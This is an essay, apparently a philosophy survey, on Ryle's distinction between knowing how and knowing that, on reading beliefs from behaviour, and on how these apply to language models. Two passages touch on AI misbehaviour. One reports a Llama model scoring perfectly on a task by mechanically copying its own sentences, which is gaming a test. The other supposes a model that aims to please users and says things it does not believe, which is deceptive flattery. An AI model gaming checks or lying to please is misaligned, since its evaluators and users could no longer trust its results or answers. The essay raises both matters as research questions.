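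The second regress concerns the step from the maxim to the deed. Even if the cook has the right maxim in mind, thinking "salt at the end" does not move her hand, so something must apply the maxim to the pan. Considering more propositions would not move her hand either, and a blind impulse could not take account of a maxim. The intellectualist therefore needs a go-between that can both take in a maxim and set off a movement. But he needed a go-between only because he thought that nothing could do both. To be consistent, he must divide it into one part that contemplates, another that executes and a third that reconciles the two, and the third part raises the same difficulty again.

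A causal theorist such as Davidson can avoid Ryle's regress by holding that a belief and a desire together cause the movement directly, without an intervening thought. But the woman who snatches up the umbrella in a fluster shows that a movement can be caused this way without being done for a reason. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed, though Ryle's argument suggests that it is not another thought.

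Ryle proposes that a person who acts intelligently does one thing in a certain manner, rather than one thing in her head and another in the world. He compares this to a tidy room, which does not contain an extra piece of furniture that makes it tidy.

### The pupil who knows every maxim

Ryle also gave the example of a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The pupil may be able to recite them all on demand and still play badly, and no further truth he could be told would make him a good player.

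An intellectualist can answer that the pupil has only memorised some words, and would make the right move if he seriously considered the right maxim when he needed it. Ryle replies that a stupid player is unlikely to think of the right maxim at that moment. Even if it occurs to him by luck, he may not see that it fits the position or how to follow it. A maxim about when to use the other maxims would leave him with the same problem.

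The same thing can happen in pure reasoning. A pupil understands the premises of an argument, P, and its conclusion, C, but does not see that C follows. His teacher points out that if P, then C. The pupil accepts this as another premise but still does not see that C follows. So the teacher adds that if P is true, and if P then C, then C is true. The pupil accepts that too, and they can go on like this for ever. Ryle took the puzzle from Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", in which the tortoise accepts each rule that Achilles offers but never draws the conclusion.

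Ryle says that the pupil "considers reasons, but he fails to reason." On his account, knowing a rule of inference means being able to move from accepting some truths to accepting others, rather than accepting an extra premise. People show that they know the rule by making valid inferences and catching bad ones, which they can do without ever having heard of logic.

Some intellectualists said that a skilled player who has never heard the maxims knows them implicitly. Ryle dismissed this as an evasion. He argued that if someone can openly accept every maxim and still play foolishly, then an expert's silent acceptance of the same maxims does not explain why she plays well. His argument seems right about anything that a pupil could recite. But later intellectualists appealed to knowledge that guides action without anyone reciting it, and the argument does not rule that out.

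Ryle thought maxims were useful, mainly for teaching beginners. But people knew how to cook, fish and argue before others drew principles from their practice: "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." Whether someone can state the principles of a skill, even perfectly, therefore does not show whether they have it.

### Skill, luck and drill

An observer who relies on performance has to tell skill from things that look like it. A beginner who makes one brilliant move may have been lucky. If he keeps making good moves, luck becomes a poor explanation, but he might have learned a fixed sequence by rote.

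Ryle separates drill from training. A trainer can drill a circus seal to perform complicated tricks, and a sergeant drills a recruit to march and slope arms in much the same way. Both can then perform perfectly out of habit, without using any intelligence. When the recruit goes on to learn shooting and map-reading, his instructors teach him to use his head. He learns what counts as a mistake and how to avoid or correct one, so unlike the seal, he can judge his own performance and teach himself.

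An observer could not see this difference on the parade ground, but could see it during a day's march across unfamiliar country. Suppose the recruit notices that a stream which should be on his left is on his right. He stops, works out where he took the wrong path and goes back. He has corrected a lapse before anyone pointed it out, in a place where nobody drilled him. If the sergeant later tells him that he relied too much on paths and too little on the shape of the hills, and he reads the next map differently, he has also learned from criticism. Bennett's imaginary bees criticised one another's dances, whereas the recruit can criticise his own map-reading without saying anything.

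Ryle applied the same test to knowledge of facts. In his example, he has memorised a table of road distances that includes the distance from Oxford to Henley. If someone tells him how far Nettlebed, a village on that road, is from Henley, and he cannot work out how far it is from Oxford, then in a sense he no longer knows the distance from Oxford to Henley, even though he can recite it. Ryle calls this "museum" possession of knowledge, in contrast to the "workshop" possession of someone who can use what he knows to solve new problems.

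These marks of skill come in degrees. They are also behaviour themselves, so an observer could wonder whether a more elaborate drill had produced them too. Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, shows that Ryle shared this worry. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle treated intelligence as a disposition that can show itself in many different ways, but he saw that blind habits are dispositions too. He therefore added that a skilled person heeds what she is doing, and he tried to explain heeding without making it a second, inner activity.

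When ordinary people and animals succeed flexibly across a wide range of situations, drill alone is an unlikely explanation, because no trainer could have prepared them for so many. But Block's imaginary machine, which has a stored reply for every occasion, is a reason to doubt that such success is all there is to intelligence.

### Is know-how a kind of factual knowledge?

For half a century most philosophers accepted Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against it in "Knowing How" (2001). On their account, a person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact, because she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. They pointed out that "she knows how to ride" has the same grammar as "she knows where to find a pump", and few people doubt that knowing where to find a pump is knowing a fact.

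They answered the regress by denying its first premise. People often use what they know without contemplating it. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob because she knows this opens the door, without needing to say so to herself. If knowledge can guide an action in this way, an intelligent act does not need an earlier act of thinking, so the regress does not start.

They also denied that knowing how to do something is the same as being able to do it. A master pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play, though she no longer can.

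The obvious difficulty is that someone who cannot ride a bicycle can still know that a certain way of riding is a way for her to ride. She might watch a cyclist go past while a friend tells her, correctly, that *that* is a way for her to ride. She would then know this fact and still fall off. Stanley and Williamson replied that she does not know it under a "practical mode of presentation". A mode of presentation is a way of thinking of something, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" are two ways of thinking of Venus. On their view, the cyclist and the onlooker think of the same way of riding under different modes of presentation.

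Critics suspect that this brings back ability under another name. If thinking of a way of riding practically means being able or disposed to ride that way, then the cyclist and the onlooker know the same fact and differ in ability. If it means something else, Stanley and Williamson need to say what, and explain why the onlooker cannot acquire it by being told. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney adds that the regress also returns, since one can ask whether a person entertains the proposition properly, or under the correct mode. An intellectualist may answer that the right mode comes into play automatically, not intelligently. Tanney responds that the proposition then no longer explains why the action was intelligent, which is what philosophers introduced it to explain.

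She illustrates the point with her puppy, Rasteau, who has learned to sit on command. He knows how to sit when told to, and he knows that he should. She thinks these are two ways of saying the same thing, and that neither is a reason to suppose he has grasped a proposition.

Stanley and Williamson seem to have an adequate reply to the first regress as Ryle stated it, because knowing a fact is a state, not an act that someone performs well or badly. But the chess pupil remains a problem for them. They can say that he knows the maxims in the wrong way, but an observer can find out how he knows them only by watching him play.

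Small thinks that Ryle's argument counts even against Stanley's later and more careful version of the view. On his reading, Ryle was mainly asking what makes an action intelligent, not whether know-how is knowledge of facts. Ryle rejected the idea that a movement which is not intelligent in itself inherits its intelligence from some inner cause, and he would object just as much if that cause were a state of know-how that had nothing to do with propositions. If Small is right, much of the recent debate about know-how has missed Ryle's point. Kremer agrees with Small that Ryle was looking for a middle position between intellectualism and its opposite.

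### Competence and performance

The pianist without arms would fail any test of piano playing. Cognitive scientists describe cases like hers using Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who takes a test of whether she understands that other people can have false beliefs. She may fail because she does not understand the wording of the question, or she may pass by guessing.

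A single result is weak evidence of competence. Suppose that competent players find the right move in 70 per cent of chess positions of a certain kind, and incompetent players find it in 35 per cent. One right move then doubles the odds that a player is competent, and one wrong move roughly halves them. Five right moves in five quite different positions multiply the odds by 32. Five right moves in the same position may do little more than double them, because a player who has memorised one reply will give it every time. Varied tests therefore provide much stronger evidence than repeated ones, which is why an observer learns more from the recruit's march than from another hour on the parade ground.

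An agent can also succeed in an unexpected way. In one case in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), the task was to write a text whose sentence lengths were the same forwards and backwards. A version of Meta's model Llama got a perfect score by copying its first three sentences, in reverse order, to the end. The paper treats this as a mechanical shortcut that worked better than explicit reasoning about the rule. But a person who thought of the trick might deserve credit for it. To find out whether the model had found a clever method or merely tends to repeat itself, someone would have to forbid copying and see what it did.

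Failures need to be interpreted with the same care. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measured language models' grammatical knowledge both from the probabilities they gave to sentences and from their answers to questions about grammar. Most did better on the first measure, so, unlike the chess pupil, they handled grammar better than they could talk about it. Part of this gap came from the format of the questions. Among Google's Gemma 3 models not yet trained to answer questions, the gap in the best-resourced languages was 0.473 for the smallest and 0.070 for the largest, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy.

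The distinction can be abused, because a determined defender can explain away any failure as a slip in performance. That explanation is worth accepting only when there is independent evidence of what went wrong. If the child passes once the experimenter rewords the question, the wording was probably the problem, but if she fails however it is worded, it is reasonable to conclude that she lacks the ability.

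### Potemkin understanding: a test of the chess pupil

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) in effect tested whether language models resemble Ryle's imaginary chess pupil. The title refers to Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

They first ask why a short exam can show that a person understands a concept. They answer that people misunderstand concepts in only a few regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a handful of questions will expose the mistake.

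Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. An interpretation *f* of a concept sorts every relevant string of text into valid (1) and invalid (0), and *f\** is the correct interpretation. *F_h* is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* such that any *f* in *F_h* that agrees with *f\** on every question in *S* must be *f\** itself. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with *f\** on all of *S* but differs from it elsewhere. By definition, no human interpretation can do that. Exams built for people are therefore safe tests of models only if models misunderstand things in the ways that people do.

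The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave them three tasks that involved using the concepts, and counted only the concepts that a model had defined correctly.

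| Task | What the model had to do | Wrong answers overall | Best and worst models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Judge whether an example is an instance of the concept | About 28% (guessing gives 50%) | DeepSeek-R1, about 24%; Qwen2-VL, 33% |
| Generate | Produce an instance that meets extra constraints | 40% | Claude 3.5, 23%; Qwen2-VL, 62% |
| Edit | Change an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance | 40% | Claude 3.5, 29%; DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, 52% |

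The paper gives the classification rate as 0.55 because it doubles the share of wrong answers, so that guessing scores 1. (The conference text of Mancoridis and colleagues has 0.44, which must be a slip, since no model scored below 0.47.)

One example closely resembles Ryle's pupil. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but it then completed a poem by using "soft" to rhyme with "out". When asked whether the words rhyme, it seemed to recognise that they do not.

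A teacher might want more than a definition before crediting a student with understanding, so the researchers simulated a stricter keystone that also required some correct classifications. Models that passed it did only modestly better on ten further questions.

They also asked each model for an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, whether that example fit the concept. With the doubling removed, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, less than 2 per cent. In another test, the models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers, and o3-mini's grade was wrong about a third of the time. The researchers regard this kind of result as a minimum estimate of misunderstanding, since either the answer or the grade must be mistaken. But a mistaken grade might also be a passing slip, which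 the distinction between competence and performance allows for.

The blog post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* objects to the claim about people. Students often memorise definitions to pass exams without being able to use them, and the study did not measure how often people who define a concept correctly go on to misapply it. The objection is serious, and Ryle would have agreed with it, because his chess pupil is a human being. If such pupils exist, a correct definition is not a keystone for people either, and a gap between defining and using does not by itself show that models misunderstand in ways no human could. The post still offers a guess that the human error rate would be below 20 to 30 per cent, and counts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

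The post also questions the material used for the psychological biases, which was 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists hired online labelled each one, and the majority label counted as correct. Whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. Rhyme schemes and payoff tables do not have this problem. In the generation task, a failure could come from extra demands rather than difficulty with the concept, since a model might have to write about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity" while illustrating a literary technique.

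Other researchers have found similar gaps between explaining a task and doing it. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that explained flawlessly how to compare two decimal numbers but could not do it reliably. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) applies Ryle's distinction to a market game in which sellers compete by choosing where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in roughly 30 per cent of cases but carried it out in only 1 of 135. GPT-5-mini did better. Under one of five conditions, it described a correct strategy in 25.9 per cent of cases and carried one out in the same percentage. The paper still reports a gap of 14.8 per cent for that condition, presumably because the cases the model described correctly were not always the ones it played correctly.

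All seven models in the main potemkin experiment are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of 2026. *Frontier Lag* (2026) warns that academic evaluations trail well behind the newest systems, and that only rerunning a test can show whether an old failure persists.

The closest recent evidence is *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which gave 15 models 400 scenarios about human rights in people's actual circumstances. Every model scored higher for understanding a situation than for reasoning about what the situation permits. The drop was 5 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model, and between 28 and 37 per cent for the four weakest, which suggests that the gap shrinks as models improve. But both scores were for written answers, so the test does not compare what models say with what they do.

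### Asserting as something done well or badly

Ryle held that making judgements is itself an activity that people carry out judiciously or foolishly, with standards of its own, so he did not think the chess pupil's case set speech against skill. On his account, discovering a truth takes skill in weighing evidence, and keeping it usable takes skill in using it. In a 1965 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that thought is something that we do "well or badly, carefully or carelessly, expertly or amateurishly", rather than something that just happens to us, like digestion.

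Brandom gives the same regress argument as Ryle to show that speakers cannot consult an explicit rule each time they speak. He draws a similar conclusion, that following explicit rules depends on a practical ability that is not itself a matter of following explicit rules.

So neither philosopher can treat rational speech as pure theory and skilled action as mere practice. The grower who says that a tomato is red, hears about the lamp and goes outside to check is correcting a lapse and responding to criticism, just as the recruit does with his map. And if speaking well about something is itself a skill, it is direct evidence of that skill and only indirect evidence of others. In people, speaking well about a task and doing it well usually go together closely enough to make interviews useful. The results for language models suggest that some machines more often have one skill without the other.

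Philosophers still disagree about whether the skill of asserting has a special place among the others. Ryle thought that reasoning in words was only one kind of rational behaviour, so the silent cook is rational in her cooking whether or not she can defend it. A follower of Brandom could agree about the cook, but would point out that she belongs to a community of speakers who can ask her what she is doing and expect an answer. The two would disagree about whether a creature was rational if it corrected its own mistakes and coped well with new situations but had never made or heard a claim.

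## Evidence from conduct as a whole: reading beliefs and desires from what an agent does

A creature that has never made a claim can still act coherently. If it goes to the river when thirsty and keeps away when crocodiles are about, an observer naturally says that it wants water and believes the crocodiles are dangerous. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, asks how an observer should infer such beliefs and desires from behaviour. He leaves speech out because he thinks we can recognise that a speaker means something only if we can already discover, without relying on language, some of what the speaker thinks and wants.

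Neither a belief nor a desire explains behaviour by itself. If the woman who takes her umbrella believes that umbrellas keep off rain, she presumably wants to stay dry. If she believed that umbrellas attract rain, the same act would suggest that she wants to get wet. An observer can make any act fit any goal by crediting the agent with the belief that the act will achieve that goal. Bennett gives the example of an animal that screams at an eagle because it wants to eat the eagle and thinks the scream will kill it. The explanation is absurd, but he wants a principled reason for rejecting it.

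Some philosophers build this dependence into their definitions. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's definitions in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). To desire something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true.

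Bennett limits the trade-off in two ways. An observer can tie an animal's beliefs to its surroundings, after checking what it can see, hear and smell. The observer can also assume the animal's desires stay fairly constant unless something detectable changes them, as when an animal that wanted food an hour ago has since gorged itself. If an animal's basic desires changed quickly and without outward signs, nobody could predict or explain what it did, and Bennett thinks evolution has left no such animals.

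These limits count against the story about the eagle. An animal that wanted to eat eagles should show some interest in a dead one when hungry, and if it has screamed at eagles before, it has seen them fly on. But we can apply the limits only after observing many episodes, so a neighbour who sees the woman leave with her umbrella once can't use them.

### Bennett's alarm call

Suppose an animal gives a particular cry whenever it sees a clear sky with a black patch near the middle that fills at least one per cent of its visual field. Bennett compares two explanations. The first is that the sight simply triggers the cry, as an innate or learned response. The second is that the animal thinks it has seen a predator and calls to warn the others because it wants its group to be safe.

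To test the first explanation, an observer should keep the black patch and vary everything else. If the animal still calls, that supports the idea of a trigger. But suppose it also calls when it hears a rustle in the grass, when it catches a certain smell, and on dozens of other kinds of occasion. The observer could list a separate trigger for each, but the longer the list, the stronger the reason to look for a single explanation of them all. Bennett describes three possible results.

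- The observer finds nothing that unites the occasions, and is left with the list.
- Every occasion turns out to include the same stimulus, such as a faint smell or a high-pitched sound, so a single trigger explains all the calls.
- The occasions have no sensory feature in common, but each gives the animal evidence that there is a predator nearby.

Bennett credits the animal with the thought "there is a predator nearby" only in the last case, and only if nothing simpler unites the occasions. He looks for evidence of a predator, not just a predator, because a predator can affect the animal's behaviour only if the animal registers it somehow. He adds that the call is most directly tied to a belief about means and ends, namely that calling will keep the animal's companions safe. The animal believes this because it thinks a predator is near.

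This is a demanding test, and it would be hard to explain the behaviour of an animal that passed it as a set of reflexes. But the method already assumes that the animal is somewhat rational. To see that a rustle, a smell and a black patch are all evidence of a predator, the observer has to judge what it would be reasonable to conclude from each. If an animal reasoned badly and took ripe fruit as a sign of leopards, the observer might see nothing in common among the things that made it call.

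### When the simpler explanation should win

Many people who study animals also follow a rule of economy that says never to attribute thought where something else explains the behaviour, or more sophisticated thought than the behaviour requires. Bennett discusses a chimpanzee called Sherman, who made the sign for a rake to another chimpanzee, Austin. Under this rule, an observer should not say that Sherman wanted Austin to *think* that Sherman wanted the rake if it is enough to say that Sherman wanted Austin to bring it. Bennett agrees about Sherman, but after accepting the rule for years, he decided that there was no deep truth behind it.

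If two explanations predict different behaviour, the observer should find out which prediction is right. Until then, the rule may be good advice about what to expect, but only because most minds on Earth happen to be fairly simple. Bennett thinks it may be bad advice about very young children, and he agrees with Andrew Whiten, who studies primates, that it might also be bad advice about chimpanzees.

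Sometimes the explanations predict exactly the same behaviour. Suppose one hypothesis is that an animal has the concepts of one, two and three but not four, and another is that it also has the concept of four but can use it only to compare groups of four with other groups. Bennett prefers the first because the second adds both a concept and an obstacle to using it. He would change his mind if the best account of how the animal grasped one, two and three implied that it also grasped four, and if there were evidence that it had other obstacles of this kind. As in any science, the choice depends on whether anything justifies the extra complexity.

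### Wanting others to believe something

It takes much more evidence to show that an animal is trying to influence what others think. If its companions always crawl under a bush when it calls, the animal may simply have learned that calling gets them under bushes. It need not have any idea why this works, since people have relied on most of their methods without knowing why.

Bennett therefore imagines companions that run, freeze, climb or dig, depending on their situation, and always in a way that would be sensible if a predator were near. It would be simpler to suppose that the caller wants them to act appropriately to the fact that there is a predator nearby than that it has the whole list of responses in mind. But this isn't enough either, because all the responses keep the companions from being eaten, and that may be all the caller wants.

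An animal's calls are good evidence that it wants to inform its companions only if the information is useful for many unrelated purposes. Bennett invents an object, a "Quark", that animals can eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts. If an animal's calls led its companions to use Quarks in all these ways, it could not be after any single outcome, and an observer could reasonably say that it wanted to inform them. Bennett accepts that perhaps no real animal does anything like this. If so, nobody will ever have good evidence that an animal wants to produce a belief. Human speech easily meets the condition, because a remark such as "the bridge is open" is useful to people with different plans.

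Bennett leaves open whether an animal that meets the standard for having a belief has an inner state that its behaviour indicates, or whether having the belief is just behaving in that way. He imagines scientists discovering that an animal's brain contains thousands of different though interrelated mechanisms, each handling one input and one output, and that no single thing in the animal is responsible for the overall pattern. He asks whether we would still say that the animal believed there was a predator nearby, and admits that he is sometimes strongly inclined to answer "Why not?"

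### The intentional stance

Dennett is more confident about that answer. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes a procedure for predicting what something will do.

1. Decide to treat it as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

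The neighbour could use this procedure to predict that the woman with the umbrella will be at the restaurant at one o'clock, because she has agreed to meet a friend there for lunch. Dennett calls predicting behaviour from physics the physical stance, and in practice nobody could use it to work out where she will be. He also describes a design stance, which predicts what something will do from what it is designed to do. The design stance is enough to predict what a thermostat will do. Saying that the thermostat believes the room is cold and wants to warm it would add no new predictions.

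Bennett collects behaviour and looks for a thought that unites it, whereas Dennett starts with the thoughts a rational agent would have and checks them against behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein class Dennett and Davidson as interpretationists, who hold that something has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by beliefs and desires. On this view, what is inside the thing does not directly matter.

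Stephen Stich objected that people often have irrational or bizarre beliefs, which nobody could predict by asking what they ought to believe. An observer can allow for this by learning what mistakes a person tends to make. Someone who knows that a friend always underestimates how long journeys take can predict that the friend will be late. But the observer is then using a fact about the friend that does not follow from assuming he is rational.

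### Radical interpretation and charity

Davidson asked how an interpreter could come to understand a speaker without prior knowledge of her language, culture or psychology. He called this radical interpretation. The interpreter faces another trade-off, between what the speaker believes and what her words mean. Suppose a stranger says "tivo" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", or it might mean "cat" if she mistakes rabbits for cats.

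Ludwig explains how Davidson thought an interpreter could interpret a stranger's speech. She first works out from the stranger's behaviour which sentences he holds true, which Davidson thought she could do before knowing what they mean. She then looks for sentences that he accepts only in some circumstances, unlike "two and two make four", which he accepts whatever is going on around him. If he accepts "tivo" when rabbits appear, she takes the sentence to be about rabbits, on the assumption that his beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true. Finally, she builds a theory that gives the conditions under which each of his sentences is true, and tests it on what he says next. One line of the theory might be: "Tivo" is true in his language if and only if there is a rabbit nearby.

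The assumption about his beliefs is part of the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must attribute largely true and coherent attitudes to make sense of an agent. W. V. Quine had introduced a milder version, advising translators to suspect their translation if it makes people say startlingly false things. Davidson later separated the demand for coherence from the demand for truth, and the two need different defences.

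The case for coherence starts from Davidson's point about Rover, that a creature cannot have one belief without many related ones. In Ludwig's example, someone who believes there is a gun in the desk drawer must also believe that guns fire bullets and that drawers open. Ludwig thinks something similar holds for a whole mind. As we imagine someone's attitudes becoming less coherent, it becomes less clear that we are imagining an agent at all, although there is no exact point at which we stop imagining one.

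It is harder to show that beliefs must be mostly true. Descartes imagined an evil demon that deceives people about everything around them. Its victim could reason perfectly and still be wrong about nearly everything. Davidson argued that a language is by nature something others can interpret from public evidence, and that they could do so only if speakers' beliefs were mostly true. Ludwig replies that a language could serve for communication even if only people with similar beliefs about the same surroundings could interpret it. He suggests that in practice we can rely on the more modest assumption that other people probably think much as we do, because they belong to our species and live in similar environments. This assumption helps us interpret a human stranger, but it helps much less with an octopus or a machine.

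Charity also has to allow for differences in what people can know. Bennett suggests that two-year-olds predict what someone will do from what they think that person wants and from their own beliefs. Five-year-olds take account of what the other person believes. The two-year-old is, in effect, too charitable, because she assumes that everyone else has the information she has.

### If interpreters assume rationality, can they discover it?

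If interpreters have to find people largely rational, the finding that people are largely rational might reflect only the interpreters' method. It also seems that no behaviour could show that someone was irrational, because an interpreter could keep adjusting the person's beliefs and desires until the behaviour made sense. Ludwig compares the demand for true beliefs to the assumption that nature is uniform. Hume argued that past experience cannot justify that assumption, because any inference from past experience already relies on it.

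One reply is that interpretations can fail. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through any ten measurements taken at different times, so the fit isn't tested until there is an eleventh. Similarly, an interpreter can explain one morning's behaviour by saying that the woman wants to get wet and believes that umbrellas attract rain. But this also implies that she will leave her raincoat at home, so if she takes it, that would count against the interpretation.

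Such tests could show that the thing being tested is not an agent at all. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that when we predict what agents will do, their rationality is an empirical assumption. Ludwig says that if agents have to be largely rational, the empirical assumption is instead that the thing is an agent. On either view, the behaviour could have turned out differently.

However, the interpretation has to predict more than a simpler account does. Someone who said that a rock wants to stay where it is and believes that keeping still is the way to do it would rarely be wrong about what the rock does, but could predict the same things without mentioning beliefs or desires. Bennett sets the same requirement for attributing a thought to the animal that calls.

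Another reply is that interpreters can identify particular lapses because most of what a person does makes sense. Davidson described irrationality as a "perturbation of reason". Ludwig discusses an experiment in which people see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to turn over as few cards as possible to check the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. Only a vowel with an even number would break the rule, so they should turn over E and 4. Many choose E and 5 instead.

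Some psychologists took results like this to show that human beings are not rational animals. But turning over the 5 was a mistake only if the participants understood the instructions, believed what they had been told about the cards and wanted to get the answer right, and the experimenters had to assume all of this to call it one.

Ludwig also mentions that in conversation "if" often suggests "if and only if", and anyone who understood the rule that way would have a reason to check the 5. This explains only part of the result, because testing an "if and only if" rule requires turning over all four cards. Ludwig adds that inattention may play a part, and that people see their mistake when someone explains it. That last fact is the best evidence that they can reason about such rules, since they might have failed to understand the explanation.

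A third reply is to treat charity as a working method that an observer can drop when it stops helping. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) turn to the social sciences, where researchers have long had to decide how to understand strange behaviour in other cultures and whether ever to call it irrational. They recommend pragmatic approaches that allow more than one kind of explanation, and argue that these help show when behaviour is irrational and better explained in non-rational terms.

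Treating charity in this way avoids the circle but gives up Davidson's claim that every agent *must* be largely rational. Those who keep the claim have to accept part of the objection. They can find out from behaviour whether something is an agent and where it goes wrong, but not whether an agent is largely rational or largely irrational, because they have ruled out the second possibility in advance.

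### Can a language model be irrational?

Language models are a hard case for these methods because they talk fluently but have neither human bodies nor human histories. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) first distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of standards that apply to her, whereas a toaster is arational because those standards do not apply to it. They ask whether the standards apply to language models before asking how consistent the models are.

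They grant for the sake of argument that models have internal states that represent the world, but deny that this is enough for belief. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas a man who only imagines that he is the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake if he isn't. In a model trained only to predict text, the internal states serve to help get the next word right, and a false but simple picture of the world might do that very well. There is also no reason to require such a model to be consistent, since the text it learned from is full of contradictions.

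Developers usually train models further, however, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters prefer truthful answers, truth can become part of what the model's internal states are for. Those states can then be beliefs, and norms of coherence apply to them. The same might happen if developers trained a model on text chosen for its truth, or connected it to the world through a camera.

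Norms of coherence also apply to degrees of belief, or credences. To measure how strongly a model believes a proposition *p*, Hofweber and colleagues consider the question "Is it the case that *p*?" They add up the probabilities that the model gives to all the ways of assenting, *A*(*p*), and to all the ways of dissenting, *D*(*p*). The model's credence in *p* is then:

cr(*p*) = *A*(*p*) / (*A*(*p*) + *D*(*p*))

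If a model gives a probability of 0.54 to assenting, 0.06 to dissenting and the rest to evasive replies, its credence is 0.54 / 0.60, or 0.9.

Hofweber and colleagues appeal to a proof by the philosopher James Joyce to argue that a model's credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not, though the two should add up to 1. We can score its inaccuracy by counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, then adding the squares of the differences between these values and the model's credences.

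| | Credences 0.7 and 0.6 | Credences 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 |
| It does not rain | 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

The coherent credences are more accurate whatever the weather turns out to be. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate however things turn out. So if a model's states aim at truth, incoherence is a fault in them.

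Even so, contradictory answers would not show that a model was irrational. It might have failed to be coherent, or it might have learned faithfully from contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues want to separate these explanations by training models from scratch on partly artificial text whose consistency researchers can control. They report that in a related experiment of this kind, a model's probabilities seemed to track how incoherent the text was, and they think this largely supports the view that norms of rationality have an effect. But a model that only fit its data would show the same pattern, so it is hard to see why the result supports that view.

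If they are right about belief, conduct alone can't show that a model has beliefs. Two models might give identical answers, but if only one had been trained in a way that rewarded truth, it might be the only one with beliefs. An observer would have to look at how each was trained. The contrast they draw between models and people is also less sharp than they suggest. They say that people learn from a coherent world, but people also learn a great deal from one another, and people often contradict themselves.

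### Does a model's conduct hang together?

An interpretationist would look for behaviour that is stable and complex enough for goals to explain it. One objection to attributing goals to language models is that they can only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires, and that some models now control robot arms. They cite a study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the second player refuses. GPT-3 tended to offer more as proposer after it had played the second player. This is weak evidence of a goal, because earlier text influences whatever a model writes next.

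Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, provide better evidence. They break a task into steps, write code, test it and change their plans when the tests fail. An observer can often predict what such an agent will do next by assuming that it believes the fault is in a certain file and wants to fix the fault.

Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications. Users set the agents' goals, and the agents they describe start each session with no memory of earlier ones. An agent's tendencies come from its original and later training and from the instructions of developers and users, with no clear order of priority. The users' role in setting goals seems the least serious complication. Ryle's recruit marches to a village because the sergeant told him to, but he still wants to get there. The mixture of tendencies matters more, since it may not amount to a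 coherent set of desires.

The most serious threat, in their view, is instability, because a small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour. One reply they suggest is that each session may create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a poem. Bennett's limits allow for this, since he lets desires change when an observer can see what changed them, and a new instruction is easy to see. But this reply does not help when a trivial rewording reverses a model's answer.

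Alternatively, the model might have one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it does not believe. Its inconsistency would then be evidence of lying. This raises the same problem as the animal that screamed at the eagle, because an observer who may add hidden beliefs and a wish to please can explain any answer. The hypothesis needs to make predictions of its own. For example, a model that aims to please should agree with users who state an opinion, and should stop agreeing when they say they would rather hear objections. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research into how models' strategies change with the wording of the prompt.

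Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right effects, so they can also look for evidence inside the agent. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. A separate program could use the model's internal activity to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this strong evidence that the model represents the board. They still leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires, because a representation has to guide behaviour in a stable way to count as a belief. A representationalist therefore needs evidence from conduct too.

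### Explaining a model's beliefs away

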